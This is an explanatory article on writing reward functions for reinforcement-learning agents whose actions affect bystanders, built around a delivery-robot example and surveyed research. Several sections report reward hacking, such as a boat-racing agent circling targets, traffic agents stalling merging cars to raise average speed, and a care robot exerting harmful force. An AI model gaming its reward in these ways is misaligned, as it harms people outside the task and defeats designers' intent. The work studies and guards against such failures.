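# Designing rewards for learning agents whose actions affect other people

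## What a reward function evaluates

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it more points. The agent's designer writes the rule for assigning points, which is called the reward function. Engineers have used reinforcement learning for board games, video recommendations, traffic control and robots, and companies also use it in training the language models behind chatbots.

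Rewarding a result is appealing because the designer doesn't need to know how to achieve it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of rewarding an agent for curing cancer. But this also leaves the agent free to choose its method by reward alone, and designers seldom think to include effects on bystanders when they write a reward for a task. A simulated maze has no bystanders, but in a hospital corridor or on a video platform, much of what matters happens to people who have no part in the task.

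### States, actions and returns

The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, and *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) gives a compact version. At each moment the world is in some state s, which for a delivery robot might be its position and whether it still has the parcel. The agent takes an action a, such as moving one square north. A transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each possible next state s′, and the reward function r(s, a, s′) gives a number for that step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that affects what happens next. The agent usually starts out knowing neither T nor r and has to explore to learn which actions earn reward.

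A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return G is the sum of the rewards it collects from the first step onwards:

G = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + γ³·r₄ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, a point counts the same whenever it arrives. With γ = 0.9, a point loses a tenth of its weight for every step of delay. The value function Vπ(s) is the return an agent can expect from state s if it follows policy π. Values allow an agent to give up points now for something better later.

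### A delivery robot

Most of what follows uses the example of a robot carrying a parcel across one floor of a building. The robot gets a reward of +10 for delivering the parcel and −1 for each step, with no discounting. The direct route takes 4 steps and blocks a corridor, which leaves a worker worse off by 6. The detour takes 6 steps and blocks nobody.

| | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
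| Steps | 4 | 6 |
| Return from the task reward | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Cost to the worker | 6 | 0 |
| Return minus the worker's cost | 0 | 4 |

The robot compares 6 with 4, takes the direct route and blocks the corridor. Along that route, its value function starts at 6 and rises to 7, 8 and 9 as fewer steps remain. The robot has learned the best policy for the reward it has, but that reward contains no term for the worker. This is a mild case of reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the written reward but badly on the one that people would have wanted.

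The bottom row of the table assumes that the worker's 6 and the robot's 6 are in the same units, but reward numbers don't come with units. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) argues that a reward of "7" means nothing on its own. A utility function gets its meaning from how it ranks the options, and stretching or shifting the whole scale doesn't change that ranking. This hardly matters for a single agent, but with two parties, someone has to choose how to convert one party's units into the other's, and the example simply stipulates a conversion.

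### Task outcome, consequences and action

A reward can score the task outcome, which is whether and how well the agent did the assigned job. For the robot, this is a parcel delivered in 4 steps or in 6. A reward can also score the wider consequences, which include everything an action changes that matters to someone, even outside the task or after it ends. The worker's lost time is one such consequence. Finally, a reward can score the action itself, such as driving into a corridor that someone is using, regardless of its consequences.

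*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical video app in which the task outcome is harder to separate from its consequences. The agent picks the next video, and the natural reward is total watch-time, which is the task outcome and is easy to measure. The consequences include whether viewers get anything out of the hours they watch, and how the app affects the people who make the videos. These creators may turn to outrage and conspiracy because the recommendations favour attention-grabbing material.

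A task reward is already a reward for consequences. Marklund and colleagues call a reward consequentialist, or outcome-based, if it depends only on what results and not on how the result came about. The robot's +10 fits this definition because the robot receives it whenever the parcel arrives, whatever the route. The −1 per step also fits, because an outcome in their model can be a whole history of observations, which includes the length of the trip. The task reward therefore scores two consequences, delivery and delay, and gives all others a weight of zero. Adding a term for the worker would make the reward cover more consequences, but it would be no more outcome-based than before. This matters because Marklund and colleagues' formal argument that outcome-based rewards become dangerous in very capable agents applies whether the reward covers few consequences or many.

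An action-based reward, which Marklund and colleagues call deontological, scores the agent's actions themselves. Suppose the designer subtracts 3 points for entering an occupied corridor. The direct route now earns 3 points and the detour earns 4, so the robot takes the detour. It will also do so when the person in the corridor is on a break and in no hurry, because the penalty applies whether or not entering causes harm. If the robot holds people up in some other way, such as by stopping across a doorway, it loses no points. Training an agent to imitate people is also action-based, because it scores the agent's actions by how closely they resemble human ones. In both cases the designer has to know beforehand which actions are good, which removes much of the appeal of reinforcement learning.

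The general form r(s, a, s′) can accommodate all of this because it depends on the action as well as the state that follows. It still has limits. The field's working assumption, the reward hypothesis, is that any goal amounts to maximising a sum of rewards. Abel and Ho discuss a result that qualifies this assumption. For some sets of policies that a designer finds acceptable, no reward function that depends only on the current situation makes every acceptable policy earn more than every unacceptable one.

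A reward function can take an earlier action into account only if the state records it. Suppose a robot travels down two corridors, and people do not mind which side it keeps to as long as it keeps to the same side in both. Left-left and right-right are then acceptable, while left-right and right-left are not. If the designer assigns points to each side of each corridor, the two acceptable policies have the same combined total as the two unacceptable ones, because both sums contain the same four numbers. The acceptable policies therefore cannot both score higher than the unacceptable ones. The designer can fix this by recording in the state which side the robot took first, so that the reward in the second corridor can depend on it. Many ordinary courtesies also depend on what someone did a moment ago, so rewarding them requires the same kind of record.

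### Effects after the episode ends

Many tasks are divided into episodes, each of which ends in a terminal state. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues define this as a state that the agent can never leave and from which it gains no further reward. The definition is convenient because it keeps the sum of rewards finite, but it also means that the return doesn't count anything that happens after the episode ends. If the robot delivers its parcel at step 4 and then stands in the corridor until the next job, the return is still 6, even though the worker has to wait for ten minutes.

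This omission is separate from the missing term for the worker. If the designer subtracted a point for every step on which somebody is waiting, the robot would still lose nothing for the ten minutes, because the episode would already be over. Running the episode for longer without a term for the worker would not help either.

Unless a reward function includes a term for what happens after an agent finishes, those events count for nothing, whether good or bad. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues test their method in a simulated world where agents gather materials and build things in a factory. Using the factory requires a key, and there is only one key and only two places to store it. Where an agent leaves the key when it finishes has no effect on its own later rewards, since it has none, but may matter a great deal to whoever comes next. Their method adds a term at the terminal state that estimates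 how well others can do from there.

Tasks that never end have no final step after which harms go uncounted, but they usually need a discount factor γ below 1, which makes later harms count for less. At γ = 0.9, a penalty of 6 that comes twenty steps from now counts as only about 0.7 in the return. A larger γ preserves more of it, but looking further ahead doesn't by itself protect other people. Gilbert and colleagues describe a self-driving car that, with too short a planning horizon, may learn to slam on the brakes just before a stop sign, making the drivers around it react defensively. With too long a horizon, it may drive well below the speed limit to save fuel or prepare for congestion miles ahead, which can provoke road rage. Because both horizons can lead to behavior that harms other people, the designer has to decide separately how far ahead the agent looks and whose harms it counts.

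### Acting among other people

Everything so far would also apply if the worker were a vase that the robot should avoid damaging. Unlike vases, people bear the effects of what an agent does, respond to it, judge it, and disagree with one another about it. An agent that acts among people is socially embedded, and each of these differences makes its reward harder to write.

A machine can do its job well while affecting bystanders in ways that are hard to see. In *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) filmed six hours of cleaning robots at work in a large European airport. They describe the robots as technically proficient but disruptive, because the robots could not adjust to people's movements as pedestrians do, recognise who was walking with whom, or take account of what a given spot was for. A robot would stop abruptly, people nearby would stop too, and nobody knew who should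 go first. A reward for clean floor and no collisions would not measure these disruptions.

People in such scenes do a lot of work to keep the robot moving. Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024) call this "accommodation work" in their study, *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*. Brown and colleagues review similar findings from several countries. In Tallinn, for example, passers-by freed delivery robots stuck in the snow. In the example, the robot's direct route may take only 4 steps because the worker stands aside. The worker's cooperation then raises the robot's return by making the trip faster, but the return does not count the burden on the worker.

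People's responses also build up over time. If the robot takes the corridor every morning at ten, the worker may start walking round by the stairs. The robot's records will then show an empty corridor and a harmless route, while the worker loses a few minutes every day. Gilbert and colleagues call this pattern exogenous feedback, in which the domain shifts in response to the deployed policy, often in ways the designer's model doesn't cover. In their view, the choice of what to put in the state, including whether people belong in it, affects privacy and manipulation as well as performance.

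People may also provide the reward. Akalin and Loutfi (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, surveyed studies with physical robots and real users, and found that most used human feedback during learning. Sometimes the person tells the robot how good its last action was, and sometimes what to do next. Teachers give more praise than punishment, and they give less feedback as training goes on, out of boredom or fatigue, so a robot's total reward can fall while its behaviour stays the same. Some of the people a robot affects may also have no way to give feedback. For example, the person waiting for the parcel might rate the delivery, but the worker in the corridor probably can't.

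The people affected by an agent's actions would not all agree on how to judge them. In an early field study of a hospital delivery robot, workflow, social, emotional and organizational factors all affected how people used it, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Mutlu's work on robots in NewScientist*. Boinot reports in *A robot as a co-worker?* that staff in the post-natal unit, where critical situations were less common and someone was always available to load the linen, got on better with the robot and saw it as a useful and necessary colleague. Relations were worse in units with more emergencies and more to do at once. A better sensor would not have settled whose view of the robot was right. Gilbert and colleagues make the same point about cities and social media, where designers cannot reconcile competing interests on technical grounds alone.

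The worker's 6 in the example is therefore one person's figure on one day. A colleague with time to spare might put the same blocked corridor at 1. The direct route would then total 5 for the two of them, against 4 for the detour, and the robot would be right to take the direct route.

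## Writing a reward by hand and finding its errors

To write a reward by hand, a designer decides which outcomes to measure, turns each measurement into a term of the reward function, and gives each term a weight. For the delivery robot, the measurements were delivery and the number of steps, and the weights were 10 and 1. The computer scientist W. Bradley Knox describes much the same process in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* and notes that the field has no best practices for it yet. The designer can make a mistake at each stage, by leaving somebody out of the measurements, rewarding a means instead of an end, or getting a weight wrong.

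### Choosing what to measure

Much of the work on these mistakes concerns self-driving cars, which affect many people besides their passengers. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists eight things that a driving reward might need to cover: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience, and effects on the world outside. The last item includes effects on pedestrians, cyclists, people in other cars and the climate. If the designer leaves one of these out, the agent can make it worse by any amount without losing any reward, as the delivery robot does with the worker's time.

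A designer can also count the same harm twice. If one term penalizes collisions and another penalizes repairs, damage to the car is counted twice and injury to a cyclist only once.

Even a well-chosen measurement can make a bad reward term. Suppose a car earns reward in proportion to how much of the route it covers. A service that always drops passengers off halfway then earns as much progress reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Knox and colleagues say they would much prefer the second service.

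### Rewarding a means instead of an end

Suppose the designer worries that the robot will take too long to discover the right door, and replaces the penalty of 1 per step with a bonus of 1 for each step towards the door. The robot can now step back and forward a hundred times and collect a hundred extra points. Without discounting, it can always score higher by delaying its arrival. Knox uses a similar mistake as a teaching example.

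Researchers call such hints reward shaping, meaning extra reward that helps an agent learn faster. A safe version exists. The designer picks a function Φ (phi) that scores how promising each state is, and adds this to the reward for each step:

γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

For the robot, let γ be 1 and let Φ be minus the distance to the door. A step closer adds 1, a step back subtracts 1, and pacing back and forth adds nothing overall. Over a completed trip, the shaping adds 4, the starting distance, whichever route the robot takes. The total reward rises from 6 to 10 for the direct route and from 4 to 8 for the detour, so the direct route still ranks higher. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) proved that, for tasks that run forever, this kind of shaping is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of behaviours if and only if the behaviours share the same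 distribution of starting states.

Ad hoc hints carry no such guarantee. One driving reward in Knox and colleagues' study penalises changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. It can also be hard to tell whether a term is a hint. Another reward favours the right-hand lane when it is clear, and Knox and colleagues point out that some US states require this by law. Keeping right is part of driving well in those states, but elsewhere the term is a hint, because keeping right is only a habit that often goes with good driving.

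The previous section's 3-point penalty for entering an occupied corridor has the same ambiguity. If people only mind being delayed, the penalty is a crude proxy for delay. On a quiet hospital ward, they may mind the intrusion itself, in which case the penalty measures something they care about.

### What the driving study found

Knox and colleagues collected 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them in detail. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, stopping conditions and length of time step, so they had to write to the researchers for much of the information. They then developed eight checks for reward functions. Failing one of the first four in the table points to a fault in the reward, and failing one of the other four is a warning.

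| Check | Result in the driving papers |
|---|---|
| Does the reward include unsafe shaping? | 13 of 19 used shaping; of the 8 examined in detail, none discussed a safety guarantee |
| Does it rank outcomes as people would? | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Does it allow too much risk? | All 9 allowed more crashes than a drunk teenage driver has |
| Can the agent learn a loophole? | No catastrophic case; one racing car hugged the middle of the track |
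| Is an outcome missing? | No count |
| Do two terms measure the same thing? | No count |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | 8 of 8 who described their process |
| Is the published description incomplete? | 9 of 10 |

The ranking check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. Presumably everyone would rather the car stayed parked. The reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, gives 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 of a point for total collision damage. Knox and colleagues estimate that a crash halfway through a one-kilometre drive returns 501 points, while staying parked returns 0. The collision penalty is too small to make a practical difference.

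Two of the nine rewards passed this check, so Knox and colleagues asked how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. One of the two, for crossing intersections, gives +1 for arriving, −10 for a collision and −0.01 per time step. The estimated returns are 0.8 for success, −1 for staying parked and −10.1 for a crash. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, driving and parking come out equal when

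−1 = 0.8·p − 10.1·(1 − p)

which gives p ≈ 0.835, or about five successes for every crash. The intersection is only about 20 metres across, so this reward favours driving even if the car crashes every 110 metres or so. The other reward was the strictest of the nine, and it still allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes as Knox and colleagues' estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. That estimate is rough, but a gap of this size leaves plenty of room for error. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be held to real-world safety standards.

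One practical argument for a small collision penalty is that an agent crashes constantly early in training, and a heavy penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues accept this, but suggest starting from a reasonably good policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. The learning algorithm can still undo a well-chosen penalty. If it clips every reward to between −1 and 1, a penalty of a million for a collision becomes the same size as a bonus of 1 for arriving.

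Knox and colleagues suggest choosing weights by pricing every outcome in money. US transport officials already do this for small risks of death, which they weigh against costs using a value of statistical life ($11.6 million in 2020). Using money would also settle the problem of units from the previous section, though what people will pay to avoid a harm depends partly on how much money they have.

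### How many blocked corridors for one delivery?

The same check works on the delivery robot. Suppose it can also refuse the job, for a return of 0, while delivering by the direct route returns 6. How many people would it have to delay before refusing became the better choice?

The reward sets no limit on how many people the robot can block. The return is 6 whether it blocks one or a hundred, because the reward has no term for them. The seven driving rewards that ranked a crash above parking have the same defect, since no crash rate is high enough to make parking the better choice.

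If the designer subtracts w points for each person blocked, a delivery that blocks k people returns 6 − w·k points, which reaches zero at k = 6/w. With w = 6, the robot gains nothing from a delivery that blocks one person. With w = 0.1, it still gains from any delivery that blocks fewer than 60 people, even though the designer could truthfully say that the reward accounts for bystanders.

The detour, which returns 4 and blocks nobody, gives a finer test. If the direct route blocks someone with probability q, it returns 6 − 6q on average, so the two routes have the same average return at q = 1/3. The designer can then ask the people on that floor whether they would accept being blocked on one trip in three to save the robot two steps, which is much easier for them to answer than what w should be.

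Muslimani and colleagues turn such comparisons into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks several behaviours, the reward ranks the same behaviours by their returns, and the score compares the two rankings pair by pair. Without ties, it is

(pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement) / all pairs

so it runs from −1 to 1. In their driving example, a success is worth 10, parking 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash is then worth 4, which puts it above parking. A person would probably put parking above the gamble. The other five pairs agree, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

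The score depends on whose ranking the reward is compared with. The robot's original reward ranks the direct route first, the detour second and no delivery last. The person waiting for the parcel would probably agree on all three pairs, for a score of 1, so a designer who consulted only that person would find no error in the reward. A worker who wants the parcel to arrive, but not if it means blocking a corridor, might rank the detour first and the direct route last. Only one pair would then agree, for a score of −1/3.

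Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient by asking 11 practitioners to choose the better of two rewards. They were right 65% of the time from the rewards alone and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient. The study was small, and nobody had to write a reward from scratch. The "expert" ranking came from the task's known performance measure, so it was less noisy than a real person's would be.

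### Tuning by trial and error

Most designers write a reward, train an agent on it, watch what the agent does, adjust the reward and try again. Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way. The danger is overfitting, where a reward works well with the algorithm and settings the designer tested but does worse than some alternative reward across a wider range of algorithms and settings.

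Booth and colleagues studied hand-written rewards in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step and cannot eat while thirsty. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. They compared 5,196 reward functions under different learning algorithms and settings, and found that the ranking of rewards under one set-up did little to predict their ranking under another. They then asked 30 experts to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward, and 68% overfitted the reward to the algorithm and settings they chose. According to Knox, one expert tried a reward that scored 138,092 with a particular algorithm but finally submitted one that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm.

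Just over half of the experts (53%) submitted rewards whose best possible policy was not the one they wanted. This result is more worrying because better testing across algorithms would not fix the problem. Most had assigned points according to how good each situation was, without working out how the points would add up. One expert gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both.

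These numbers fail when the food is fifteen steps from the water. An agent that sets out for the food arrives without getting thirsty only about one time in five, since 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21. If it eats, it soon gets thirsty and has to walk fifteen steps back at −1 each. An agent that stays by the water gets 0.3 on most steps, so the best long-run policy under this reward is to stay there and go hungry.

Knox and colleagues accept some trial and error. A designer can use it to tune a shaping term that is kept separate from the true reward, and can revise the true reward after learning something from a test about what people want. But a designer can correct only the problems that appear in tests. If an agent that will work among people is tested on an empty floor, it never blocks anyone, so nobody thinks to add a term for blocking people.

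Two lines of research try to make the process less dependent on the designer's choice of tests. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that searches for situations in which the current reward leads to bad behaviour. In simulations with an artificial designer, it recovered good rewards faster than picking test situations at random or by apparent difficulty. One situation it found was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the self-driving car crashed. The other approach is to have the agent take the written reward less literally. In *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), the agent treats the reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind, and plans cautiously in unfamiliar situations, where that evidence is weak.

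Language models now do much of the trial and error in writing rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six systems in which a model writes candidate rewards as code, a learning algorithm trains an agent on them, and the model uses the results to write better ones. These rewards typically far outperform human-written ones on benchmarks, but the benchmark score can also leave out things that matter. In one simulated care task, a robot scratching a patient's itch earned at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

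In walking and crawling tasks, nine of 67 trained policies passed the same 75% mark, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, both co-authors of the paper, but the researchers also wrote simple programs that hopped backwards or rocked in place and earned comparable rewards. This suggests that the fault lay in the benchmark's reward and not just in the training.

### Discounting

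The discount factor γ can change which behaviour is best even if every term and weight in the reward is right. Suppose a shortcut earns the robot 1 point now but harms a worker one step later, for which the reward subtracts 2 points. The shortcut is worth 1 − 2γ, so a robot that maximises discounted reward will take it when γ is below 0.5 and avoid it when γ is above 0.5.

Knox recommends working out how long it takes for discounting to shrink a reward to a tenth of its value. Driving agents often act every 0.1 seconds. At that rate, it takes 2.2 seconds with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, 23 seconds with γ = 0.99, and nearly four minutes with γ = 0.999. One of the ten driving papers used γ = 0.9 with 0.1-second steps, so a collision 4.4 seconds ahead would count for 1% of its full penalty.

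The weight an agent gives to a future harm depends on the length of a step as well as on γ. With γ = 0.99, a harm one minute away keeps about 55% of its weight if the agent acts once a second, but only about 0.2% if it acts ten times a second. An engineer who shortens the step to make the delivery robot react faster, without changing γ, also makes it give far less weight to the delays it will later cause people.

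Designers often use a low discount factor (γ) because it makes learning more stable. Knox therefore separates the γ that defines the task from the γ inside the learning algorithm. If a task has an end, Knox would leave its definition undiscounted and judge the trained policy by its full return, whatever γ the algorithm used during training. This evaluation exposes harm caused by the algorithm's discounting, but the agent may still have learned the harmful behavior.

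### Deriving the reward from objectives

The checks above find faults in an existing reward. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) try to avoid such faults with a procedure that starts from an ordinary-language description of the task.

The designer lists the task's objectives and asks why each one matters. For example, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" are both ways of saving time, so "minimise time" replaces them. This should keep the reward from including objectives that are only means to other ones. The designer then chooses a measurable quantity for each remaining objective, such as trip duration in seconds.

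The procedure doesn't guarantee that anyone will think of bystanders. In Shi and Knox's driving example, the objectives are time, cost, collisions and passenger discomfort, and the measure for collisions is peak acceleration or jerk. A slow collision with a cyclist might barely register on that measure.

There will usually be more measurements than the designer wants to pay for, so the designer next chooses a cheaper set. To do this, they draw a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects and give each measurement a cost. A measurement is covered if the designer selects it, or if it has causes in the graph and all of them are covered. The aim is to cover every measurement that matters at the lowest total cost. Shi and Knox prove that this is equivalent to the standard problem of finding the cheapest way to cut a network in two, which computers can solve quickly.

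For the delivery robot, suppose the harm to the worker depends on how long the robot blocks the corridor and on how urgent the worker's errand is. Measuring the harm directly costs 3, timing the blockage costs 1, and finding out the urgency costs 4. The designer can cover the harm by measuring it, for 3, or by measuring both of its causes, for 5, so measuring it directly is better. If the designer forgets to include urgency in the graph, timing the blockage seems to cover the harm for 1, but the reward then gives the same penalty for delaying a nurse running to an emergency as for delaying someone walking to lunch for the same length of time. The result here depends entirely on Shi and Knox's assumption that people can work out the causal relationships.

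The last stage sets the weights by asking someone to choose between pairs of made-up outcomes. Each answer rules out some of the possible weights, and the method picks questions that cut the remaining range roughly in half. Suppose blocking a corridor is as bad as between 0 and 16 robot steps. The designer asks whether the robot should take an 8-step detour to avoid blocking someone. If the answer is no, the weight is below 8, and the next question is about a 4-step detour. Four answers narrow the range to a width of 1. With n weights, the number of questions grows roughly as n times the logarithm of the required precision. The earlier method that Shi and Knox consider closest to theirs also chooses comparisons to shrink the range of weights, but it produces probabilities for the weights instead of a definite region.

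If the person answers one question carelessly, the method permanently discards the correct weights. It also needs a single set of answers, so if the worker and the recipient disagree, someone has to decide between them before the method can start.

Shi and Knox give proofs for the selection stage and rely on known results for the number of questions. They did not train an agent, run an experiment or try the procedure on users, so we don't yet know whether it helps non-experts write better rewards, as intended.

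### Reward Reports

A reward can also become wrong after deployment. Once the worker takes the stairs to avoid the robot, for example, a penalty for blocking people no longer has any effect. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) propose in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* that the team behind a system keep a public record of what it optimises, why, and what has changed. An earlier white paper by Gilbert and colleagues had presented Reward Reports as documents to be written before deployment, to complement existing ones about models and datasets. Under the later proposal, the team revises them for as long as the system runs.

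A report has six parts:

- **System details:** who runs the system, and when this reward is in use.
- **Optimisation intent:** the goal, the measures in the reward, other measures that the team watches, and known cases of reward hacking.
- **Institutional interface:** who has a stake in the system, and how they can contest its decisions.
- **Implementation:** how the team built the reward, including how it scaled the terms, and what the agent can observe.
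- **Evaluation:** the tests, and how far they predict behaviour in use.
- **Maintenance:** when the team will revisit the report, which events should make it do so sooner, and a log of changes.

For the delivery robot, the team could track how many people use the corridor without making that number part of the reward. A sharp fall could trigger a review, which might reveal the worker on the stairs. The template also suggests giving a group of affected people the power to demand an audit, so the worker would not have to wait for the team to notice. None of this corrects the reward automatically, so somebody still has to read the report and be willing to change the system.

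Gilbert and colleagues wrote example reports for Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero, the film recommender MovieLens and the traffic-control project Project Flow. They worked on the BlenderBot 3 report with that system's designers, and set up a public repository that others can contribute to. The examples show that one template can fit very different systems, but they are much weaker evidence that companies will keep such reports up to date, because the people who proposed the format also wrote the examples.

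## What happens when a proxy reward is optimised

Even a carefully checked reward function probably contains some mistake, so it matters how much harm a small mistake can do. Researchers call the reward an agent trains on a proxy reward because it stands in for the intended reward. The intended reward would express everything the designers and the people affected want, but nobody can write it down in full.

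To define reward hacking exactly, someone has to decide what counts as doing badly by the intended reward. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, compare the agent with a base policy, which is some existing way of doing the task, such as the way people drive now. If J(π, R) is the average return of policy π under the intended reward R, an agent that optimises a proxy is hacking it when

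J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)

Suppose the delivery robot replaces a human porter. The robot is hacking its reward if it leaves people worse off than the porter did, however well it scores on the task. It isn't hacking its reward if it improves on the porter even slightly, though it may fall far short of the best possible robot.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known early case, an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players score by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and did not finish the race, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

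### Larger networks and sudden failures

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether more capable agents hack their rewards more. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulations: highway traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained neural networks of different sizes on these proxies. The largest network had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the simulation.

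As the networks grew, the intended reward fell for five of the nine proxies.

| Error in the proxy | Example from the traffic simulation | Proxies for which the intended reward fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 1 of 4 |
| Wrong measure | Average speed in place of commute time | 3 of 4 |
| Wrong scope | Speed measured only near a merge | 1 of 1 |

Nine proxies are too few to rank the kinds of error, but three of the four wrong weights did no damage here.

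In one traffic task, the agent controls a few cars trying to join a highway full of simulated human drivers. The intended reward penalises long commutes, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped their own cars on the ramp, leaving the passengers stuck. This raised the average speed because the cars on the highway greatly outnumber those on the ramp. Most drivers gained slightly, but a few people ended up much worse off, a harm that average speed hardly measures.

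In four of the five cases the fall was sudden. Networks behaved acceptably up to a certain size, above which they switched to a different strategy, a change Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. A designer who tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning.

The intended reward also fell when Pan and colleagues increased capability in other ways, by training a Riverraid agent for longer or giving the traffic agent finer control over its cars. It fell slightly when they gave the epidemic agent more test results. But more capability didn't always lower the intended reward. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive and shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better under this proxy and also scored more points in the game, which was the intended reward.

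Two of the failures depend on a debatable choice of intended reward. In the epidemic simulation, the proxy covered public health and the economy but left out political cost. The larger network imposed restrictions before hospitals filled up, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because restrictions without visible illness may cause unrest, though some public health officials might call it a success.

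In the insulin simulation, the proxy was the patient's health risk, and the intended reward was the cost of treatment to a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk further but gave more insulin, and the treatment cost more overall. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit saves the price of about 4,200 units. Laidlaw and colleagues later used an insulin simulation in which health was the intended reward and the cost of insulin was the proxy. An agent that spends more to lower the risk may therefore be hacking its reward or not, depending on whose wishes define the intended reward.

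Pan and colleagues also tried to detect hacking automatically by measuring how far an agent's actions differed from those of a trusted smaller network. They tested three detectors on five tasks. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

### When a proxy stops tracking the intended reward

Agents can hack proxy rewards that are not obviously bad. Pan and colleagues found that the proxy and the intended reward were usually positively correlated, even when hacking occurred.

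Laidlaw and colleagues explain this by asking which behaviour the correlation describes. A designer usually pictures how people behave now and picks a measure that works for that behaviour. Among ordinary drivers, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore require a proxy to have a positive correlation r with the intended reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces:

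r = average of [(proxy − its mean) / its standard deviation] × [(intended − its mean) / its standard deviation]

This requirement excludes rewards that were never reasonable. Training an agent on the negative of the intended reward would have terrible results, but nobody would call that reward a proxy.

The delivery robot shows how the correlation can break down. Suppose someone is in the corridor on half of all trips. The porter nearly always took the detour on those trips but blocked the corridor once in every 20 trips. The intended reward is again the task reward minus the cost to the worker.

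| Corridor and route | Task reward | Intended reward | Porter's trips | Robot's trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, direct | 6 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Occupied, detour | 4 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Occupied, direct | 6 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| **Average task reward** | | | 5.1 | 6 |
| **Average intended reward** | | | 4.8 | 3 |

On 19 of the porter's 20 trips the two rewards are identical, and over all 20 their correlation is about 0.49. A designer who studied the porter's records would have good reason to use the task reward. Given that reward, the robot takes the direct route every time. The average task reward rises from the porter's 5.1 to 6, but the average intended reward falls from the porter's 4.8 to 3. The robot earns a task reward of 6 on every trip, so the task reward no longer distinguishes good trips from bad ones.

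Laidlaw and colleagues tested their definition in five settings: traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing, a chatbot, and a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. In all five, the proxy correlated with the intended reward under the base policy, and optimising the proxy pushed the intended reward below the base policy's level.

### Staying close to familiar behaviour

If a proxy is reliable only for familiar behaviour, the designer can penalise the agent for straying from it. Laidlaw and colleagues train the agent to maximise

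J(π, proxy) − λ·√χ², where λ = σ·√(1 − r²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the base policy. The penalty is weaker when the correlation r is higher. The quantity χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the agent's behaviour has moved from the base policy. It is calculated by dividing how often the agent produces each combination of situation and action by how often the base policy does, averaging this ratio over the agent's own behaviour, and subtracting 1.

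The ratio is 1 on trips through an empty corridor and 10 on trips through an occupied one, because the robot makes ten trips through an occupied corridor for each one the porter made. The average ratio is 5.5, so χ² is 4.5. With λ at about 0.87, the penalty is about 1.8, twice the 0.9 that the robot gained in task reward. Copying the porter now scores higher than always taking the direct route.

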